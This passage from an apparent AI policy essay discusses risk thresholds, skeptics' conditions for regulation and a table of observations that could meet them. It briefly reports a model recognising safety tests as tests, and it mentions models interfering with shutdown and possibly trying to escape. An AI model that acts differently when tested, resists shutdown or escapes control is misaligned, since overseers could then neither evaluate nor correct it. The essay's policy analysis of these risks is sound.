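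A serious weakness of current thresholds is that companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. After METR studied Anthropic, Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had apparently already crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company and an outside observer can therefore know about an acceleration while the public is still waiting to learn whether it crosses the threshold.

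Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likes such checkpoints but doubts that current tests can support them. Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. She also explains that some experts think checkpoints come too late, because a model that crosses the threshold already exists, so hackers could steal it or it might try to escape. The threshold should therefore be well below the level people fear, although a lower threshold will cause more false alarms.

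Among the skeptics, Buterin comes closest to endorsing a triggered rule. Under his proposal, governments would build the ability to pause hardware in advance and use it only when they saw warning signs, but he has not named a measurement that would count as one. No known statement by Thierer, Casado, Cowen, Ball, Andreessen or Verdon endorses an international rule of this type.

A rule that takes effect only after researchers demonstrate a large marginal risk would nevertheless fit Casado's demand for evidence, and it would barely affect developers before then. People who distrust governments could still fear that officials would lower the threshold or never lift the rule. The expiry date and the requirement that two institutes agree partly address that fear.

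### Which conditions could be met in time

Several skeptics never said what observation would satisfy them, so some of the observations in the table are inferred. The last column assumes that at least three years remain before serious damage, but nobody knows whether that is true. If only one year remained, there would barely be time for even a treaty as fast as the test ban.

| Condition | Observation that would meet it | Who could measure it | Before serious damage? |
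|---|---|---|---|
| People understand how AI works (Verdon) | Researchers correctly predict how new models will behave before testing them | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Doubtful, since they can't yet reliably explain models' outputs |
| A harm has the five properties (Thierer) | Trials or near misses show that a catastrophic harm is probable | Government testing institutes | Possibly, but a harm that is also "immediate" leaves little time for a treaty |
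| Researchers understand marginal risk (Casado) | Large trials show how much AI adds to what people can do with the internet | Testing institutes and universities | Yes for misuse, but he hasn't said how large an effect would be enough |
| The danger is a testable hypothesis (Andreessen) | Successive models interfere with shutdown more often in the same trial | Developers and outside evaluators | Partly, because models may recognise the test |
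| Someone publishes a model of the disaster (Cowen) | Equations fit past incidents and predict new ones | Economists and AI researchers | Doubtful, because there are few incidents to fit |
| Markets price the danger (Cowen) | Prices move in a way that growth, inflation and policy can't explain | Economists who study share prices and interest rates | Uncertain, since investors may react late or never |
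| Liability is too weak (Ball, Buterin) | Credible estimates of damage far exceed what developers and insurers can pay | Insurers and economists | Yes from estimates, but an actual bankruptcy would come too late |
| Governments can handle the power (several libertarians) | Officials apply published rules equally and judge models accurately | Courts and outside auditors | Clear rules within a year or so, but a long record of good judgment would take longer |
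| Rivals obey a treaty without mass surveillance (Thierer) | Trial inspections catch deliberate violations without exposing users' data | Inspectors from both countries | Possibly, if both governments start building and testing the equipment now |
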